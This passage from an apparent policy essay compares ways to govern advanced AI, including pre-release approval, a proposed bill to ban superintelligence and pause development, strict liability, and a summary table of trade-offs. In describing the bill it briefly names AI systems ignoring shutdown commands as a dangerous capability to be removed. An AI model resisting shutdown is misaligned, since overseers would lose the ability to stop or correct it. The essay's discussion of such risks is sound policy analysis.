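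Even a regulator with the power to block releases might delay a useful model, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Testing and paperwork also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. And approval before release comes too late to control what a model does inside the company that built it. A government could require approval before training instead, but then the regulator would have no finished model to test, so the knowledge problem would be worse.

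### A pause or a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger law in September 2026. They say *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

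If the agency is not ready, OpenAI's plan lets developers release a model anyway, and the public bears the risk. The bill instead keeps the pause in place until the agency is ready, which means the public goes without whatever good the new models would have done.

A pause deals directly with the control problem because it stops developers from making more advanced models while people decide what to do. It depends less on early disclosure than most other answers because it can begin without new evidence from developers. But officials would still need information to catch secret training and to decide when development could safely resume. Judging by the option-value calculation, a pause is worth much less if researchers learn little from it.

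The bill defines superintelligence too broadly. Its definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a court might decide that the permanent ban covers some of them. With penalties this severe, developers would probably also avoid harmless work that the ban might cover.

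Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger overall, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent this, but other governments might refuse to cooperate. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Several current employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

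### Liability after harm

Courts award damages after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying them can change a company's decision beforehand. The developer in an earlier example released its model too soon because it would bear only a third of any loss. If it expected to bear the whole loss, it would wait. Legislators would not have to predict the harm, because the developer, which usually knows the most, would make that judgment.

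Bullock mentions legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for required insurance, punitive damages and strict liability for certain harms. Under strict liability, a developer must pay even if it took reasonable care. This avoids long arguments about how careful a company should have been with a technology that nobody fully understands.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a company has $50 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. This gives it reason to spend only about a tenth as much on prevention as the danger warrants. Requiring insurance would narrow the gap, if any insurer would cover so large a loss. Khan adds that compensation cannot undo a catastrophe.

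Victims also need evidence that a particular model caused their loss. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of similar companies, which could show that the developer was unusually careless. OpenAI's plan supports liability for severe harm and rejects blanket protection for developers, but doesn't specify what standard of care courts should apply.

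### The answers compared

| Answer | Effect on the knowledge problem | Effect on the control problem | Dependence on disclosure | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parson's adaptable controls | Eases it slightly by investigating speculative dangers | Eases it by allowing early, adjustable limits | Moderate | Needless limits that voters find hard to change |
| Radical optionality | Eases it through reporting and testing | Prepares for control but gives little power to stop a release | High | Acting too late |
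| Thresholds agreed in advance | Does little about unforeseen dangers | Eases it by settling the response early | High | A bad measurement, or a danger nobody listed |
| Approval before release | Eases it by making developers produce evidence | Eases it for public release but not for internal use | High, but developers have a reason to disclose | Delaying a useful model or approving a dangerous one |
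| OpenAI's evaluation without a veto | Eases it if CAISI finishes in time | Does little, because the developer still decides | High | Release despite a warning |
| Pause or ban | Helps only if research on the dangers continues | Eases it while developers obey | Low at the start, higher for enforcement | Losing benefits, or moving development abroad |
| Liability | Leaves the judgment to the developer | Encourages caution but acts only after harm | Moderate, because victims need proof | Harm too large to repair or pay for |

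Collingridge would ask how easily a government could correct each error. A regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it a month later, although people who needed it will have lost that month, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once a developer has published them. This favours requiring approval or a short pause before releases that nobody could reverse, and lighter rules for models that a developer can withdraw. But laws can become entrenched too. A temporary pause could last for years if the new agency never felt ready, so legislators would need to set a date on which the pause would end unless they voted to continue it.
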